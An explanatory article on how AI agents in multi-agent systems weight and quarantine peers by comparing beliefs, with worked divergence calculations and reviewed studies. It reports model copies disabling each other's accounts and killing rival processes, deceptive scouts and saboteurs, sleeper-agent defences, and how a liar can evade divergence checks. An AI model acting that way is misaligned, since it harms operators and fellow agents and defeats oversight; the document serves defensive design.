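# Trust and quarantine among AI agents based on differences in their beliefs

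## How agents score and isolate peers by comparing beliefs

A multi-agent system is a group of AI programs, or agents, that exchange messages while they work on a task. Each agent usually sees only part of the situation and relies on the others for the rest, and some of what they report will be wrong. To limit the damage, each agent can compare its beliefs with those of the others, give less weight to agents whose beliefs differ more from its own, and cut off any whose beliefs differ too much.

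The agents in these schemes are peers, meaning that none has authority over another. A belief is the set of probabilities an agent assigns to some hypotheses after taking its evidence into account (statisticians call this a posterior). A faulty agent is one whose reports are unreliable because it has made an error, has been taken over by an attacker, or intends to mislead. Designers compare beliefs to find faulty agents. Most of the problems with these schemes arise because the comparison finds agents that disagree, and these may not be the faulty ones.

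### One cycle with five agents

Suppose five agents, A through E, monitor a company's network, and each estimates the probability that an intruder has compromised a certain server. A reports 0.10, B 0.15, C 0.10, D 0.20 and E 0.90.

Agents first report their beliefs as probabilities rather than bare conclusions, because a probability also shows how sure the sender is. In *The Cost of Consensus*, Farr, Cruickshank and colleagues (2026) simulated teams of four agents searching a grid of 2,500 cells for a hidden target. Teams that broadcast their most probable cells with their probabilities succeeded substantially more often than teams that broadcast a single best guess.

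Each agent then computes a divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. A common choice is the Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD), which runs from 0 for identical beliefs to 1 bit for beliefs with no overlap. Here A uses its own belief as the reference belief, the one a peer has to match. A designer could instead use the group's average or median belief, or a prediction of what the peer should believe given what it can see.

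A now turns the divergences into trust weights, which set how much each report moves A's own belief. Under a very simple rule, for example, an agent's score is 1 minus its divergence from A, and its trust weight is its share of the total score.

| Agent | Reported probability | Divergence from A (bits) | Score | Trust weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (itself) | 0.10 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.22 |
| B | 0.15 | 0.004 | 1.00 | 0.22 |
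| C | 0.10 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.22 |
| D | 0.20 | 0.014 | 0.99 | 0.22 |
| E | 0.90 | 0.531 | 0.47 | 0.11 |

To pool the beliefs, A multiplies each report by its weight and adds up the results. This gives 0.22, compared with 0.29 for a plain average of the five reports, because E's weight is now about a tenth instead of a fifth. As is standard in mathematical models of how people learn from their neighbours, the weights sum to one and an agent always keeps some weight for itself. *Non-Bayesian Social Learning with Heterogeneous and Time-Varying Aggregation Rules* (2026) also allows agents to revise the weights over time.

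The last step is quarantine, which temporarily or permanently blocks an agent from sending messages, writing to shared memory or acting. If the threshold score is 0.5, A quarantines E, and A's estimate drops to 0.14. The next cycle begins without E's evidence.

*DynaTrust* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) isolates untrusted language-model agents to defend against sleeper agents, which behave well until some trigger sets them off. Every agent starts with a trust score of 1.0. When a score falls below about 0.3, the system removes all of that agent's links and installs a replica with the same role but without the suspect memory. DynaTrust scores agents by auditing the instructions they send each other, not by comparing their beliefs, but the same isolation step could be used with any trust score.

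The outcome also depends on which agent applies the rule. B's and D's beliefs are slightly closer to E's than A's are, so B and D would score E at 0.54 and 0.60 and keep listening to it. E would cut off A and C.

### Two situations behind the same numbers

In the first case, E is faulty, perhaps because someone misconfigured it or an attacker is using it to raise a false alarm. In the second case, only E has read the log that shows the intrusion, while the other four have seen ordinary-looking traffic.

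The five reported numbers are identical in both cases, and every step of the cycle uses only those numbers, so A computes the same divergence, assigns the same weight and imposes the same quarantine. This improves A's estimate in case one, but in case two it excludes the only agent with decisive evidence, and A settles on 0.14 while an intruder is inside the server. A different divergence formula would not help, because it would also give the same result in both cases. To tell the cases apart, A needs information beyond the reports, such as the log itself, E's past record, or knowledge of what E could see.

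A peer that disagrees may have data the receiver cannot see, or it may have misread data that both share, and the disagreement alone does not reveal which. *Agents That Model Agents* (Chergui, Fernández-Martínez and colleagues, 2026) makes this point with a simulated mobile network in which the lone dissenter is right. Five small language models manage one cell of the network during a signalling storm, when a mass of devices trying to reconnect jams the control channels and ordinary data traffic collapses. Four of the agents had no training on storms and took the low traffic to mean that the cell was idle. The fifth, which had been trained on storms and tracked connection attempts, diagnosed the problem correctly. A divergence gate, which rejects any report whose divergence exceeds a fixed threshold, favoured every mistaken peer over the correct one. Acting on the mistaken diagnosis by switching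 off capacity would turn the congestion into an outage.

*Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (Anthropic, 2026) describes an experiment in which a Claude model acts as a listener and makes ten to fifteen decisions, such as which route to take, about a world it knows only through four scouts. One scout lies at a fixed rate, and the listener isn't warned. Because the scouts' reports overlap, a lie eventually contradicts an honest report, and the listener can do well by dropping a scout that two others contradict. As the lying rate increased, Mythos 5's accuracy stayed near 85 percent, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62 percent.

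The other experiment is close to case two. Groups of four agents choose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts they all share favour the wrong option, and facts that only individual agents hold favour the right one. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85 percent of the time, and groups of the other models did so between 17 and 36 percent of the time, although a single agent holding all the facts scored close to 100 percent. An agent that discounts outliers more readily will catch more lying scouts but also ignore more lone witnesses, so Anthropic concludes that adjusting one general level of scepticism cannot fix both problems.

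### Why peers judge one another at all

Agents have little need to compare beliefs when they can check in time who was right, but often they cannot. In the simulation by Chergui and colleagues, the agent has to act before the control loop closes at 100 milliseconds. In the server example, a forensic investigation might take days. Some designs do tie trust to results. In *Deterministic Conflict Resolution for Shared Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), an agent's trust changes only after an outside party has ruled on an outcome. One variant in *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (2026) sets trust in advance from each agent's performance on warm-up questions, which requires someone who already knows the answers.

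There may also be nobody to rule on what an agent did. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) warns that in large networks of agents that trade and delegate work, responsibility is hard to trace and central oversight may not be possible. Its proposals include permanent identities for agents, reputations based on past performance, and a separate sandbox around each agent. An agent that breached trust would quickly lose its credentials and the assets it had staked as a bond. If monitoring detected a sudden jump in an agent's capabilities, the system could quarantine it automatically, and overseers would have a procedure for restarting agents they had stopped without good reason. None of these triggers is a difference in belief. Most of them require someone to establish what an agent did, and belief comparison attracts designers because it avoids that step.

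Some current deployments rely on an arbiter more than others. In one of Anthropic's experiments, 45 agents searched 15 open-source projects for security flaws and reviewed each other's findings on a shared forum. They found 266 flaws with the model Mythos Preview, but a separate arbiter agent made the final decision on each finding. Agents that meet in open markets have no arbiter and, in Anthropic's words, "no colleague who remembers them". Bariach and Law (2026), in *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms*, expect agents to meet copies of themselves and strangers from other companies, with no fines or reputations to restrain them.

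The AI Village, a long-running public experiment that now has 27 agents, gives some idea of how peers judge each other when left to themselves. Kozobarich's *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* describes a game the agents played in which secret saboteurs tried to hide references to eggs in shared code. DeepSeek noticed that GPT-5 had indented its code badly, mapped the irregular spacing onto the letters E and G, and took the result for a possible hidden signature. No such pattern existed, but the group voted GPT-5 out. Kozobarich observes that when several agents in the Village settle on an interpretation, they start to treat their agreement as evidence for it.

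Language models also err by trusting peers too much. Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026) found in *Epistemic Context Learning* that agents tend to follow misleading peers blindly, partly because they are inclined to agree in general and partly because they are poor at judging who is reliable. A numerical rule at least applies the same standard every time, although it measures only the distance between beliefs.

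### What a low score can mean

A trust weight is one agent's own setting for one peer. A reputation is a score that builds up over many interactions and often pools the views of several judges. *Subjective Logic Operators in Trust Assessment* (2013) distinguishes what an agent learns from dealing with a peer directly from reputational information, which it gets from others that have dealt with that peer. The difference matters once agents share their scores. A can distrust E after a single round, with no history between them. If A and C then publish their scores, a newcomer that has never exchanged a message with E will start out distrusting it because of one disagreement about one server.

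Trust in the everyday sense usually needs some history. In the experiments in *Trust Between AI Agents* (2026), agents with memory spent less effort checking a teammate once it had a good track record, but increased it again after a single failure. A divergence score is available before there is any track record, but it measures only how similar the two agents' beliefs are.

A also can't tell from a low score whether E is mistaken or lying. E may believe 0.90 because it misread a log, or it may believe 0.10 and report 0.90. A sees only the report, so the divergence is the same in both cases. The right response depends on which it is, because showing E the correct log might correct an honest mistake, but a liar that knows the rule can report numbers close to everyone else's until lying benefits it.

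Agents can also agree on the facts but want different things. D might accept E's estimate of 0.90 but still object to taking the server offline, because its job is to keep the service running. In another of Anthropic's experiments, three copies of the same model each had to rewrite the same program in a different language, and none knew at first that the others existed. They soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose, disabled each other's accounts and wrote scripts that kept killing rival processes. Their conflict came from their instructions, so comparing their beliefs about the code would have done little to settle it.

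Conflicting goals also make the reports less informative. Chergui and colleagues apply an economic model in which a sender whose aims differ from the receiver's has a reason to exaggerate, and the receiver knows it. As the gap between their aims widens, the sender can credibly convey only coarser categories. When the gap reaches one quarter on the model's scale, the sender can convey nothing, because it would send the same message whatever the truth was.

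### A family built from older parts

Few schemes use belief divergence throughout the cycle of scoring and isolating peers, and no standard defines them. Designers have assembled them from work on different problems in several fields.

The weighting step has a close precedent in sensor fusion, which combines readings from several instruments. Xiao (2018), in *Multi-sensor data fusion based on a generalised belief divergence measure*, uses a version of the Jensen-Shannon divergence to decide how much support each sensor has from the rest, and adjusts the readings accordingly before combining them. In one example, three sensors put at least 0.90 on one hypothesis and a fourth puts 0.98 on another. *A Networked Method for Multi-Evidence-Based Information Fusion* uses a sensor's credibility to decide whether to include its data at all. Discounting the sensor that disagrees is reasonable when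 all the sensors observe the same motor, as in Xiao's application to fault diagnosis, but much less reasonable when one of them, like E, may be observing something the others cannot.

Models of social learning introduced ways to pool agents' information according to trust. In *Detection of Malicious Agents in Social Learning* (2024), the weight on the link between two agents is the level of trust that one places in the other's information. Research on misbehaving vehicles and robots added penalties. The transport scheme in *A Trust Management and Misbehaviour Detection Mechanism for Multi-Agent Systems* (2019) rewards every agent that joins a consensus and revises its trust in any agent that contradicts the majority. *Trust-Awareness to Secure Swarm Intelligence from Data Injection Attack* (2022) comes closest to the full cycle of comparing, scoring and isolating peers. Its detector classifies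 an agent's distance as normal or anomalous, the agent's trust score rises or falls accordingly, and a threshold on that score determines whether the agent is treated as an attacker.

Standardisation efforts have so far started from signals other than belief comparisons. IETF's *AGTP-TRUST* (2026), an Internet-Draft that is still a working document, describes a trust score between 0 and 1 that a governance authority computes and signs. Its example inputs are provenance, attestation, behavioural history and peer reputation.

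Philosophers of science had meanwhile studied nearly the same rule without recommending it. In *Endogenous Epistemic Factionalization* (2018), simulated agents give less credence to a peer's evidence the further the peer's beliefs are from their own. The paper uses this model to explain how a community splits into factions that disagree on several unrelated questions.

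## Measuring how far two agents' beliefs differ

Any rule that lowers trust as beliefs diverge first has to turn two beliefs into one number. The usual starting point is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how poorly a belief Q stands in for a belief P:

KL(P, Q) = Σ P(h) · log₂[ P(h) / Q(h) ]

The sum runs over the hypotheses h, and P(h) is the probability of h under P. Logarithms to base 2 put the result in bits. In the server example, the two hypotheses are that an intruder has compromised the server and that no intruder has. With A's 0.10 as P and D's 0.20 as Q, the divergence is 0.1 · log₂(0.1/0.2) + 0.9 · log₂(0.9/0.8), or about 0.053 bits.

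Swapping A and D changes the answer to 0.064 bits, which is awkward because the distance between two peers should be the same in both directions. A bigger problem would arise if A reported exactly 0. The divergence from E's 0.90 to A's belief would then be infinite, because the formula would divide by zero, and that one overconfident report could make every score that depends on it unusable.

### The Jensen-Shannon divergence

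The Jensen-Shannon divergence avoids both problems by comparing each belief with the average of the two:

JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P, M) + ½ KL(Q, M), where M = ½ (P + Q)

The order of the two agents no longer matters. M also gives some probability to every hypothesis that either agent considers possible, so the result is always finite, as *Metrization of powers of the Jensen-Shannon divergence* (2023) explains. *Lectures on Entropy. Part I* (2018) derives a fixed maximum of 1 bit, so designers can use a rule such as "1 minus the divergence" and always get a score between 0 and 1.

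For A and D, the average belief is 0.15. A's belief is 0.0157 bits from that average and D's is 0.0130 bits, so the JSD is about 0.014 bits. For A and E, the average is 0.50 and each belief is 0.531 bits from it, so the JSD is 0.531 bits. If A had reported 0 instead of 0.10, its JSD from E would have been 0.758 bits, which is larger but still usable.

| Peer | Reported probability | Total variation from A | JSD from A (bits) | Square root of JSD |
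|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.004 | 0.064 |
| C | 0.10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.014 | 0.120 |
| E | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.531 | 0.729 |

The third column shows the total variation distance, a simpler alternative. It is the largest gap between the probabilities that two agents give to the same event, and *Distances between probability distributions of different dimensions* (2020) calls it possibly the most classical measure of its kind. With only two hypotheses, it is the difference between the two reports. E is 8 times as far from A as D is by total variation, and 37 times as far by JSD. JSD therefore gives less weight to small disagreements relative to large ones, and a threshold chosen for one measure won't suit the other.

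The last column matters when agents combine distances. A true distance, or metric, has to satisfy the triangle inequality, which means that a detour can't be shorter than the direct route. JSD doesn't satisfy it. Going from A to D (0.014 bits) and then from D to E (0.397 bits) adds up to about 0.41 bits, less than the 0.531 bits directly from A to E. The square root of JSD does satisfy it. The same detour is 0.120 plus 0.630, or 0.750, which is more than the direct 0.729. *A new metric for probability distributions* (Endres and Schindelin, 2003) proves that the square root is a metric, and data-analysis software such as *ELKI* (2019) includes it as a standard distance. A can therefore add its own distance to D and D's distance to E, and conclude that E is at most 0.75 away without seeing E's report.

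### Differences that JSD misses

Suppose one agent is 99 percent sure that a backup is intact and another is 99.99 percent sure. The first puts the chance of failure at one in a hundred and the second at one in ten thousand, but their JSD is only about 0.005 bits, roughly the same as between A's 0.10 and B's 0.15. Moving from 0.10 to 0.15 takes evidence only 1.6 times as likely under one hypothesis as under the other, while moving from 0.99 to 0.9999 takes evidence 101 times as likely. A designer who cares about rare failures can instead compare the logarithms of the odds, which makes the gap between 0.99 and 0.9999 ten times the gap between 0.10 and 0.15.

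JSD also ignores any order among the hypotheses and the consequences of confusing them. If three agents are certain that a network is idle, busy and overloaded respectively, each is exactly 1 bit from each of the others. But mistaking an overloaded network for an idle one may be far worse for the operator than mistaking it for a busy one, so Chergui and colleagues weight their divergence by how serious each confusion is.

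A reported probability also doesn't show how much evidence is behind it. A and C both report 0.10, so the JSD between them is 0, but A may have checked ten connections and C ten thousand. One more suspicious connection should then move A's estimate much more than C's. Agents could send a measure of certainty alongside the probability, as they do in the telecom simulation, but Chergui and colleagues say that getting reliable certainty values from language models is an open problem.

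### Agreeing on the hypotheses

Two beliefs are comparable only if they cover the same hypotheses, and agents that work in ordinary language may define their hypotheses differently. Suppose E's 0.90 consists of 0.30 for an attack and 0.60 for a security test that the company itself ordered. If A counts only attacks as compromise, A should compare its 0.10 with E's 0.30. The JSD is then 0.047 bits instead of 0.531, so most of the apparent disagreement came from the agents' different definitions of "compromised".

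Coarse hypotheses can also hide disagreement. If two agents both report a 0.90 chance of an intruder, their JSD is 0. But if one assigns the whole 0.90 to an employee and the other assigns it to an outsider, listing these as separate hypotheses raises the JSD to 0.90 bits. The designer's choice of hypotheses therefore determines which disagreements the system can detect.

In *Epistemically-Constrained Belief Harmonization*, by Kostka and Chudziak, the designer first fixes a finite list of hypotheses, such as candidate diagnoses or possible outcomes of a review, and converts each language model's scores into probabilities that add up to one. Some agents can't tell all the hypotheses apart, perhaps because their training data ends too early, so the method adjusts the target to the distinctions each agent can represent. Chergui and colleagues have each pair of agents compare only the vocabulary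 they share, so the group doesn't need a common list. Both approaches suit a network controller better than an open-ended research project, where the correct explanation may not be listed yet.

### Getting a probability out of a language model

A conventional statistical program stores its belief as numbers, which a peer can request. A language model produces text, so a designer has to choose how to extract a probability from the model.

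The simplest method is to ask each agent what it believes. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) ends each multiple-choice question by asking for an answer and a probability from 0 to 100. This works with any model, but the stated probability is generated text and may partly reflect how the model follows instructions.

A second method uses the probabilities that a model computes for each possible next token (a word or part of a word). If the question is whether an intruder has compromised the server, the probability of "yes" relative to "no" can represent the model's belief. Companies that sell access to their models often don't disclose these probabilities. For longer answers, the designer also has to combine the probabilities of several tokens, some of which depend more on phrasing than on substance.

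The third method is to ask the same question many times and count the answers. An agent that says "yes" in nine runs out of ten is assigned a belief of 0.90. Each run costs money and takes time, and a small number of runs gives a coarse estimate. If A samples two identical agents ten times each, and each has a 10 percent chance of saying "yes" on any run, then in nearly one comparison in five, one agent will produce no "yes" while the other produces two or more. The measured divergence between them will then be at least 0.108 bits, more than seven times the divergence between A and D. Repetition also fails to expose a consistent mistake, since a model that gives the same wrong answer every time looks certain.

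*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) warns that confidence signals are not interchangeable, because a model's token probabilities can be well calibrated when its stated confidence is not, or the reverse. If some agents in a group stated their confidence and others supplied token probabilities, the group would be comparing different quantities.

Combining stated confidence with agreement between runs can separate correct answers from wrong ones better than either signal alone. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (Del, Kängsepp et al., 2026) tested three open reasoning models on 17 tasks and measured how often a correct answer received a higher confidence score than a wrong one. In mathematics, confidence stated once achieved 71 percent, where chance is 50 percent. Averaging stated confidence with the agreement between two runs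 achieved 84 percent, better than either signal alone with eight runs. However, this test measures only how well the scores rank answers. JSD uses the scores' actual values, which can be far too high even when the ranking is perfect.

### How well calibrated the numbers are

An experiment that began in August 2026 shows how large that difference can be. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to pick open geometry conjectures it had at least an even chance of settling, and to estimate its chance for each. Its estimates averaged 0.617 on the 87 conjectures that survived an audit, but it settled nine of them, a rate of 0.103. Its ranking was still informative, since it settled 4 of the 17 conjectures it had rated at 0.75 or above, compared with 5 of the other 70.

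The model was forecasting its own abilities, on problems it had selected for being solvable, so these forecasts probably show more overconfidence than forecasts about a server log would. They still show how miscalibration can affect a divergence score. If a peer reported the correct average of 0.103, it would be 0.22 bits from the model's 0.617. The group would see a substantial disagreement, and the calibrated agent might well be the outlier.

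Results on easier questions are more mixed. ConfidenceBench covers 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, most of them since superseded. It uses the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where a correct answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower is better, and an agent that guesses among four options and reports 25 percent confidence scores 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer who had internet access and one minute per question. Five models scored worse than guessing with 25 percent confidence. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite at 0.367, stated a confidence either close to 25 percent or above 80 percent for nearly all its answers.

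Small models, which are attractive for large groups of agents because they are cheap, can be even less informative. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), instruction-tuned models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state nearly the maximum confidence more than 90 percent of the time, whether or not they are right. With such agents, the JSD is close to 0 when two of them give the same answer and close to 1 when they don't, so it adds little to a simple count of how many agents gave each answer.

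More training doesn't necessarily fix this. *Position* (2026), which argues for models that describe their own behaviour consistently, points out that calibration can get worse after reinforcement learning. A designer can correct a model's stated probabilities after training by checking how often the model is right when it states 0.60 or 0.90, and replacing each stated value with the observed frequency. But that requires questions with known answers, which designers had hoped to do without.

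### When wording looks like disagreement

The same model can also give different probabilities for the same answer to the same question, depending on the prompt. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, took answers from five open models and measured the token probability of each answer in several contexts. The average was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer, which asked for a best guess and a probability. Two agents with those averages as their beliefs would be 0.27 bits apart, about half the divergence between A and E. The ranking of the answers by probability also changed, so rescaling the probabilities would not fully correct the difference. A correction fitted in one context did not carry over to another.

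Minor changes to a prompt do less harm. *Look It Up* (2025) used two similar requests to get confidence scores from GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet on 100 questions, and the scores correlated at between 0.84 and 0.88. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (Xia, Ulmer and colleagues, 2026) tested ten confidence methods across 11 models and found most of them stable when the instructions were reworded but the question stayed the same. Kim and Kang's contexts differed more, since one asked for a guess and its probability and another asked only the question. The results suggest that agents can tolerate small differences between prompts, but that giving each agent its own role and long instructions, as multi-agent systems often do, could produce much larger differences.

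Xia and colleagues also found that most of the methods barely reacted when the meaning of the answer changed. On one set of science questions, stated confidence differed by only about 0.03 more between two answers with different meanings than between two answers with the same meaning. This can be a serious problem for yes-or-no questions. If E says "yes" with 90 percent confidence in one run and "no" with 90 percent confidence in the next, its reported probability of an intruder falls from 0.90 to 0.10, and its two reports are 0.531 bits apart.

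When an agent rates a peer's claim instead of only comparing numbers, its rating can depend more on how the claim is written than on whether it is correct. Kim and Kang gave models answers to rate without saying where they came from. On average, a correct answer received only 0.056 more confidence than another model's plausible wrong one. Writing a correct answer in its standard form instead of an equally correct alternative raised confidence by 0.114, about twice as much. Models also rated their own wrong answers slightly above those of other models.

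This noise tends to make agents distrust peers they agree with. Divergence can't be negative, so when two agents hold the same beliefs, any error that affects them differently pushes the JSD above zero. A designer can estimate the size of this effect by asking one agent the same questions repeatedly, with the variations in wording that the system will produce, and computing the divergence between its answers. A divergence from a peer that falls within that range is not evidence of disagreement.

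### Different words, same belief

Researchers who study groups of language models sometimes apply the JSD formula to the words that agents write. They count how often each agent uses each word, treat the frequencies as probabilities and compare them. The result measures differences in vocabulary rather than in beliefs.

The messages "the server is compromised" and "an intruder got in" express the same belief but share no words, so the Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) between their word frequencies is 1 bit, the maximum. The JSD between "the server is compromised" and "the server is not compromised" is only 0.108 bits, because the two messages share four words even though they contradict each other. A quarantine rule based on word frequencies could therefore isolate an agent that agrees with the others while still trusting one that contradicts them.

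Roles make this worse, because an agent told to criticise proposals will use different words from an agent told to make them, even if both expect the same proposal to succeed. Agents that remember earlier rounds may also settle into their own habits of phrasing, so their word divergence could rise over time while their beliefs stay the same. That rise may be useful for studying how agents specialise, but it isn't evidence that any of them has become less reliable.

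Comparing actions has a similar weakness, because actions depend on goals as well as beliefs. D, for example, accepts E's estimate but still won't take the server offline. Inferring beliefs from text or behaviour requires judging which hypothesis each message or action supports. Xia and colleagues used another language model, GPT-4o, to decide which answers meant the same thing, and acknowledge that such a judge can introduce its own biases.

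## Turning divergence into a trust score

The weight A should give E depends on more than the divergence of 0.531 bits. The designer also has to choose a curve that converts divergence into weight, a reference belief, and a way of carrying scores from one round to the next, and decide whether agents share their scores.

### The shape of the curve

The simplest curve is a divergence gate, which gives a report either full weight or none. The linear rule used earlier, 1 minus the JSD, lowers the weight steadily, as does the mistrust rule in O'Connor and Weatherall's model of scientific communities. An exponential rule falls fastest at small divergences and then levels off:

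w = exp(−k · JSD)

The constant k sets how sharply an agent's weight falls as its disagreement with A grows. With k = 5, A gives B, C, D and E weights of about 0.98, 1, 0.93 and 0.07, and gives itself a weight of 1. If A pools the five reports with these weights and divides by their sum, it gets 0.15, compared with 0.29 for a plain average. With k = 1 the result would be 0.24, and with k = 20 it would be 0.13.

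The curves differ most for strong reports. The table shows A's pooled estimate when E's report changes and the other four stay the same.

| E's report | Gate at 0.5 bits | Linear (1 − JSD) | Exponential (k = 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.16 |
| 0.50 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.17 |
| 0.90 | 0.14 | 0.22 | 0.15 |
| 1.00 | 0.14 | 0.19 | 0.14 |

Under the gate, A's estimate drops from 0.28 to 0.14 when E's report rises from 0.87 to 0.88. The exponential rule has no such sudden drop, but E shifts A's estimate most by reporting about 0.50, and reporting more confidence than that shifts it less. If E has read the log and is 90 percent sure of an intruder, it would bring A closer to the truth by understating its belief.

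A designer can also cap the effect of a surprising report instead of discounting it. In *Robust Trust*, Dworczak and Smolin (2026) study an agent with some private information and one adviser, who reports truthfully with a known probability and may otherwise send any message. Under the rules that do best in the worst case, the agent takes advice at face value if the resulting belief falls inside a "trust region", and otherwise acts as if its belief were on the region's edge. If A's region ended at 0.60, A would respond to advice that would have moved it to 0.90 by acting as if its belief were 0.60, whereas a gate would discard that advice. The result depends on knowing how likely the adviser is to be truthful, and A does not know this about E.

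Steeper curves also make the trust score more sensitive to measurement noise. Sampling alone can produce a divergence of 0.108 bits between two identical agents, which would cut a peer's weight to 0.58 with k = 5 and to 0.12 with k = 20. A designer who switches from bits to natural logarithms also has to raise k from 5 to about 7.2 to keep the same curve.

Most designers hand-pick the curve that converts divergence into a trust score. *Trust as Predictive Precision* derives one from a model in which agents exchange noisy messages. The paper defines trust as the precision an agent should assign to a source's messages. Each agent learns this precision by minimising its prediction error, after allowing for noise and for differences in how the two agents represent the world. The curve therefore depends on how well a source's messages predict something, so comparing two beliefs is not enough to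 determine it.

Trust does not have to fall as divergence rises. *SFAD* (2026), a method for making language models more factual, pairs a generalist model with a specialist and multiplies the JSD between them by the specialist's certainty. When the product is high, the method steers the generalist towards the specialist. If certainty is measured as 1 minus the entropy of the report in bits, E would score 0.28 in the server example and D 0.004, so A would give E's report far more weight. The rule is reasonable when the designer already knows which model is the expert. Among peers of unknown quality, it would favour whichever agent was most overconfident.

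### Whose belief is the standard

Suppose the server is clean but A has misread a log and reports 0.90, while its four peers all report 0.10. If A uses its own belief as the reference, it gives each peer a weight of 0.07 and ends up at 0.72. Now suppose that A and one peer correctly report 0.10, but an attacker makes the other three report 0.90. The same rule now protects A, which ends up at 0.18. If A instead uses the group's median as the reference, its peers correct its mistake in the first case, but the attacker misleads it in the second.

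| Situation (the server is clean) | Own belief as reference | Group median as reference |
|---|---|---|
| A alone is wrong | 0.72 | 0.11 |
| Three hostile peers report 0.90 | 0.18 | 0.86 |

The choice of standard therefore depends on which failure the designer expects. If agents measure divergence from the group's belief, a lone agent's mistake gets corrected, but a majority can control the standard. Measuring divergence from an agent's own belief resists a hostile majority but leaves that agent's mistakes uncorrected.

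An average is a weaker standard than a median because a suspect agent's extreme report can shift it more. In the original example, E's report of 0.90 raises the average to 0.29, which reduces E's divergence from 0.531 to 0.305 bits and triples its weight to 0.22. Against the median of 0.15, E's weight is only 0.10. A designer who prefers the average can leave out each agent's own report when judging that agent.

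The transport scheme in *A Trust Management and Misbehaviour Detection Mechanism for Multi-Agent Systems* judges agents against the largest group that agrees. For each pair of reports, it computes a degree of conflict by multiplying the total variation distance between them by each agent's certainty. Two fully certain agents that report probabilities of 0.10 and 0.90 have a conflict of 0.80, but if each is only half certain, the conflict is 0.20. The scheme links agents whose conflict is below a threshold, finds the largest linked cluster and averages its members' opinions. It then measures each agent's conflict with that average and classifies agents above the threshold as misbehaving. A central broker reruns the calculation before it lowers its trust in an agent, and lowers it more for larger conflicts.

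In a simulated road junction, thresholds between 0.15 and 0.20 worked best. At lower thresholds the scheme flagged ordinary measurement noise, and at higher ones it missed real faults. The scheme assumes that most agents near any event are honest. As a safeguard, the broker can keep a few hidden observers, which are trusted agents that measure the same events but stay silent until they detect misbehaviour.

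The junction simulation also let a roadside sensor that was classified as misbehaving recalibrate itself, using the divergence between its own opinion and the reference. Over 1,000 runs, the sensor's average estimate of its offset was 0.250 metres, and the true value was 0.25. This works when the sensor is at fault, but if the cluster were mistaken, the same calculation would lead a correct sensor to adopt the cluster's error.

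### Allowing for what each agent can represent

A fairer standard for a peer is what it ought to believe given what it can see. Kostka and Chudziak build part of this idea into a scheme with several specialists, such as language models with different tools or training data, and a critic that coordinates them. Each specialist has a partition, which sorts the hypotheses into groups that it cannot tell apart, and it must give equal probability to every hypothesis in a group. One round has five steps:

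1. The critic computes the plain average of the specialists' beliefs.
2. The critic moves its target part of the way towards this average. The new target is β times the old target plus (1 − β) times the average, mixed with a small share ε of the uniform distribution.
3. Each specialist computes a weight, α = exp(−κ · JSD), from the divergence between its own belief and the average.
4. Each specialist projects the target onto its partition, replacing the probabilities in each group with their mean.
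5. Each specialist moves a fraction α of the way from its current belief to the projected target.

The paper describes α as reliance on the specialist, but in these equations it sets how far the specialist itself moves. The critic averages all specialists equally, however much they diverge. Suppose the five agents in the server example were specialists, with κ = 1.8 and a target equal to their average of 0.29. After one round, A would move from 0.10 to 0.28 and E from 0.90 to 0.48. E's report would still count for a fifth of the average, and its divergence would only slow its own move towards the group. The scheme therefore doesn't protect the other agents from a faulty one.

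The trust score α also cannot quarantine an agent, because it never falls below 2 to the power of −κ. This minimum follows from Kostka and Chudziak's use of natural logarithms, which limits the JSD to ln 2. In their two scenarios, the minimum is 0.44 (κ = 1.2) and 0.29 (κ = 1.8). Their convergence proof depends on it, because a specialist with a weight of zero would never move.

The first scenario is a peer review with three specialists, one each for novelty, methodology and clarity. Each aspect can be strong or weak, which makes eight hypotheses. Each specialist starts with a probability of 0.80 that its own aspect is strong and cannot tell whether the other two are strong or weak. The critic starts with a probability of 0.40 that the proposal is strong in all three. After 30 rounds, with β = 0.7 and ε = 0.01, every specialist is within 3.36 × 10⁻⁹ of its projected target and 1.33 × 10⁻⁷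 of the target itself. The distance from projected targets is 1.64 × 10⁻² with either one-time pooling of the beliefs or repeated averaging among the specialists, and 5.06 × 10⁻² with no harmonisation.

These numbers measure how closely the specialists agree, and the equations show what they agree on. Two of the three know nothing about novelty and give it 0.50, so the critic's first average for novelty is 0.60 rather than 0.80. Each later round moves the average closer to 0.50. A divergence as small as 1.33 × 10⁻⁷ is possible only if the target has become almost uniform, with each aspect having a probability of about 0.50 of being strong, which means the specialists have lost the favorable information each had about one aspect.

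The second scenario concerns a new technology and has four hypotheses: recent data confirm that it is viable, the matter is uncertain, older theory had already shown problems, or recent data reveal harmful side effects. One specialist has an old training cutoff and can distinguish only the older-theory hypothesis from the rest. Another can distinguish all four, and a third can distinguish the first two from the last two. The critic starts with probabilities of 0.65, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.10. For the outdated specialist, the projection averages the probabilities of the first, second and fourth hypotheses, so its target is 0.30 for each of those and 0.10 for older theory.

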